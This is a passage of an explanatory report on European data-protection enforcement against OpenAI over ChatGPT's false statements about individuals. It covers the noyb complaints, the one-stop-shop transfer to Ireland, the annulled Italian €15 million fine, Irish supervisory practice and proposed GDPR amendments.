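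### Whether Hamburg still holds its view

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, was still presenting the theses in a law journal in September 2024 (Fuchs (2024), in *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models*). In May 2025 he gave evidence at the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, where a consumer association was trying to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to Pesch, Fuchs explicitly abandoned the view that models contain no personal data. Pesch relies on two people who attended, one from the plaintiff's side and one independent observer. The official minutes cover the six-hour hearing in three pages and record only that Fuchs made a statement.

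HmbBfDI's own publications suggest the same but do not confirm it. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), an HmbBfDI notice to users updated five days after the hearing, says that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that its influence cannot be removed. HmbBfDI's annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), similarly says that the data of millions of users has flowed irrevocably into Meta's model. The report's account of the Cologne hearing does not mention a change of position.

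These statements are technically compatible with the 2024 paper, since data could influence a model without remaining in it as personal data. But they are odd things for an authority to write if it believes the model contains nothing about those users. Pesch's report is therefore plausible, but it relies on witnesses rather than a published retraction. OpenAI could still cite the paper's arguments, but presenting them as Hamburg's current position would be risky.

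### What depends on the answer

The 2024 paper describes a person who enters their own name into a chatbot and receives false information, an example very close to Holmen's case. HmbBfDI accepts that this person can demand access, rectification and, where applicable, erasure for the input and output. Even if the paper's thesis were correct, noyb could still complain about ChatGPT's output.

The thesis would defeat claims to see or correct the model. HmbBfDI holds that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself, so Holmen would have no right to make OpenAI correct false data in the parameters. noyb could still ask OpenAI to correct the output by fine-tuning the model, but OpenAI could answer that a filter would achieve the same result.

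If the model holds personal data, the right of access covers that data too. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a company could give the model a range of prompts and report the details that recur, with a warning that the result is approximate. OpenAI could do this for Schrems even if it cannot read individual facts from the parameters. The company would also need a legal basis for storing or distributing the model, as well as for training it.

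HmbBfDI's third thesis, that unlawful training does not affect later use, also depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB accepts it for a model that is truly anonymous. If personal data remain in the model and the same company uses it, authorities must decide case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful too. A different company using the model should have checked how the developer obtained the data, and in particular whether an authority or court had already found a breach. In every case the authority can also act against the training itself and, if proportionate, order the developer to delete the model. Neither of noyb's complaints alleges that the training was unlawful, so what the model holds about each man matters more in those cases.

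VISCHER's test suggests that whether a model contains personal data about Schrems may depend on which form of his name is used. There is no comparable test for Holmen. If the model produced the murder story only by chance, its parameters may contain little about the murders for fine-tuning to correct.

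## Why no authority has yet decided

noyb filed its complaints in Vienna and Oslo, but both are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has published no decision on either. The GDPR's rules on which authority handles a case explain part of the delay. Those rules also led a court to annul the only fine that a European authority had imposed over the launch of ChatGPT.

### The one-stop shop

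When a company's processing substantially affects people in more than one member state, as it does with ChatGPT, the GDPR's "one-stop shop" puts the authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment in charge. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and the EDPB settles any unresolved dispute. If the complaint is rejected, the authority that first received it issues the decision, so the complainant can challenge it in a court at home. Other authorities can act alone only in special cases, for example when a matter affects only people in their country or needs urgent temporary measures.

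OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The recognition came eight days after OpenAI refused to correct Schrems's date of birth and about ten weeks before noyb complained.

noyb asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop shop. It argues that OpenAI's Irish office does not control the model. The GDPR offers some support for this, because Article 4(16) looks for the place where a company takes decisions about the purposes and means of processing. In February 2024 the EDPB advised that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it takes those decisions and can have them carried out. If staff in San Francisco decide how OpenAI trains and corrects its models, then on noyb's view no authority has the lead and each can act for people in its own country.

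But Article 4(16) sets that test for companies with establishments in several member states. The one-stop shop also covers a company with a "single establishment" in the EU, and the GDPR does not expressly require that establishment to take the decisions. noyb's argument is therefore weaker if the Irish subsidiary was OpenAI's only EU establishment.

### From Vienna and Oslo to Dublin

The Austrian authority was reluctant from the start to keep Schrems's complaint. According to noyb's case log, the authority tried to broker a settlement with OpenAI on 23 May 2024, less than a month after noyb filed the complaint, and announced that it would send the case to Ireland if this failed. In June it asked noyb to clarify its request about the one-stop shop. In July it withheld OpenAI's letter from noyb as confidential, then conceded that the letter was not confidential, having already sent noyb the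 full document. It also gave noyb two weeks to challenge a notice on settlement, and noyb objected on both procedure and substance.

On 6 September 2024 the Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone. By 20 January 2025 the Irish authority had passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. Nearly nine months had gone by by then, mostly spent on whether the parties could settle and who should handle the case if they could not.

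Holmen's complaint moved faster. noyb filed it in March 2025, and according to noyb's log, the Irish authority was the lead by 30 June. In October 2026, Meyerdierks and Jansen confirmed that the complaint was still with the Irish authority.

By early December 2026, the Irish authority had had Schrems's complaint for more than 22 months and Holmen's for about 17. noyb still listed both as pending that autumn, and no draft decision appears in its logs. The GDPR sets no general deadline for deciding a complaint. Under Article 78, a complainant can go to court if the authority gives no update on the case for three months, but the authority can prevent this by sending a progress report.

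### The Italian fine

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted much earlier, when OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU and every national authority could act on its own territory. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later the Garante temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the fault, its reasons included the lack of a legal basis for training, the lack of age checks, and ChatGPT's false statements about people.

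On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the prohibition if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later imposed the fine, recounts them. One was a tool through which people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, could have inaccurate data about them corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to delete the data. The Garante thus accepted erasure as a substitute for rectification, which helps OpenAI against someone like Olejnik, who asked for a correction.

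By the end of April, OpenAI had published a notice about its use of personal data in training and forms for objecting and requesting deletion. It had also let users keep their chats out of training and added a check on users' declared age. On rectification, it said only that it was still researching the matter and that people could send requests by e-mail or through the deletion form.

In November 2023 OpenAI gave the Garante a fuller answer, saying that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise excluded the personal information from ChatGPT's output. Less than three months later it told Schrems that it could not correct his date of birth. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning did not work for Schrems, but then the Irish authority should ask whether OpenAI tried it. The earlier statement also helps Holmen, because fine-tuning is the remedy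 noyb requested for him.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- given people too little information;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

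Inaccuracy was one reason for the Garante's 2023 prohibition, but it was not among the breaches the Garante later fined. The Garante ruled only on conduct it considered finished and sent Ireland the file on conduct it considered ongoing. ChatGPT's false statements about people seem more like ongoing conduct, so that file may well have covered accuracy. Even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have given noyb a precedent on hallucinations.

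### The annulment

On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the entire decision, including the fine. It upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, and did not examine the other nine. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment mid-case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which it considered authoritative though not binding. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, but Ireland took the lead on 15 February and the Garante did not decide until November. In the court's view, the Garante should have handed over the case as soon as Ireland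 took the lead.

The Garante had argued that this rule applied only to continuing breaches. The 2019 opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, but the court took this as referring to the most common cases. The court also considered the Garante's distinction unworkable. If jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was over, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew which authority could act, and several authorities might divide one company's case.

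In *Establish, Then Escape?* (June 2026), Christakis and Monga object that the court took power away from Italy without showing that Ireland had gained it. Ireland leads because OpenAI has an establishment there, but the conduct that the Garante fined was over before Ireland recognised that establishment. If the Irish authority cannot punish that conduct either, no authority can. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an office and have it recognised a month before the first fine, and all of those authorities would lose their pending cases.

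This is a serious objection. The court had good practical reasons for wanting one authority in charge, but those reasons hold only if that authority can act on the whole case. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

The problem is smaller for noyb's complaints. OpenAI refused Schrems's request shortly before Ireland took the lead, but he complained afterwards, and the breach arguably continues until OpenAI meets the request. noyb filed Holmen's complaint more than a year after Ireland took the lead. The judgment hurts noyb in another way, because the court treated the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's single establishment without examining who controls the model. The court didn't examine this because the Garante itself accepted that Ireland had the lead from February 2024. noyb could still raise the question of control elsewhere.

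The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared the day after the ruling, when the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal. Christakis and Monga's summary of their June article mentions no appeal.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Forum suggests that several national investigations may have been absorbed or frozen because OpenAI moved to Ireland. The Court of Rome likewise noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin. This might also explain why the Polish authority, which had promised a decision on Olejnik's complaint in 2025, has been silent, but there is no direct evidence for this.

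### Supervision without formal decisions

Ireland's Data Protection Commission does much of its work on AI through what it calls supervision. Its September report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this as a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the authority before launching them in Europe. The aim is to change a design before it affects anyone. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that the authority credits this work with significant improvements in compliance.

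There is evidence for that beyond the authority's own account. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and output filters. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Italy's 2023 ban also led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks, whereas the later fine came to nothing.

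On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission also announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but had now committed not to do so (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*, 2026). Some have also promised not to train on specially protected data, such as health records. The statement does not name the companies.

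Such commitments probably protect more people than an order about one man's birthday would, and they take effect without years of appeals. But the December statement covers the use of data for training, not accuracy. The September report has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none devoted to accuracy. It also defines supervision as work done outside other tools "such as complaints or inquiries". Supervision may lead OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, but it leaves the complaints of Schrems and Holmen undecided and does not establish what the accuracy principle requires of other companies.

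noyb accuses the authorities of inaction. In October 2026 noyb counted 408 of its 890 cases as pending. Its separate list of AI cases had 20 entries that autumn: the Austrian complaint against OpenAI, 11 complaints against Meta and eight against X. Fourteen were pending after more than two years, six were lost, and noyb had won none.

These figures are better evidence of slowness than of inaction. The Irish authority was involved in several of the lost Meta cases, so it has helped close some of noyb's AI complaints, and many of the pending cases involve authorities in other countries. noyb also adds to the backlog it complains about by filing many complaints. Still, neither a heavy caseload nor success in supervision explains why the authority has not decided the OpenAI complaints. Each concerns one person and a short list of alleged breaches, and the authority has the power to make OpenAI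 disclose what it can correct.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

While the complaints are pending, the EU is considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its stated aim is to reduce companies' compliance costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the separate part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law.

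The European Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed this, and the supervisor warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states also rejected it, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their position, which they agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 and announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the present definition. The change would have done little for OpenAI, because people who ask ChatGPT about someone usually supply the name themselves.

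The member states did accept a new rule on AI, which the European Commission numbered Article 88c and the Council calls Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training is disputed. The new article would write its use for AI into the GDPR.

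noyb attacked a leaked draft in September 2026, in *AI: EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans*. It argued that companies could use almost any personal data they had ever obtained, including data about people who had never been their customers, as long as the use had something to do with AI. It also objected that the European Commission had chosen a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. The Council's final text refers to the right to object and to companies' existing duties, but noyb replied in October that these would apply anyway.

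noyb is right about that, but its claim that such processing would "automatically be lawful" seems too strong. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the legal basis would remain Article 6 of the GDPR. That article allows processing for a legitimate interest only where the person's own interests and rights do not override it. Article 88bis would make it harder to argue that training needs consent, but a company could still lose the balancing test in a particular case.

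Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the European Commission.

Neither change would alter the accuracy principle or the right to rectification. A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data and must also keep the data accurate, so Article 88bis would not excuse a false statement about Schrems or Holmen. noyb's complaints do not dispute OpenAI's legal basis, and the Irish authority has no reason to wait for the amendments before deciding the complaints.
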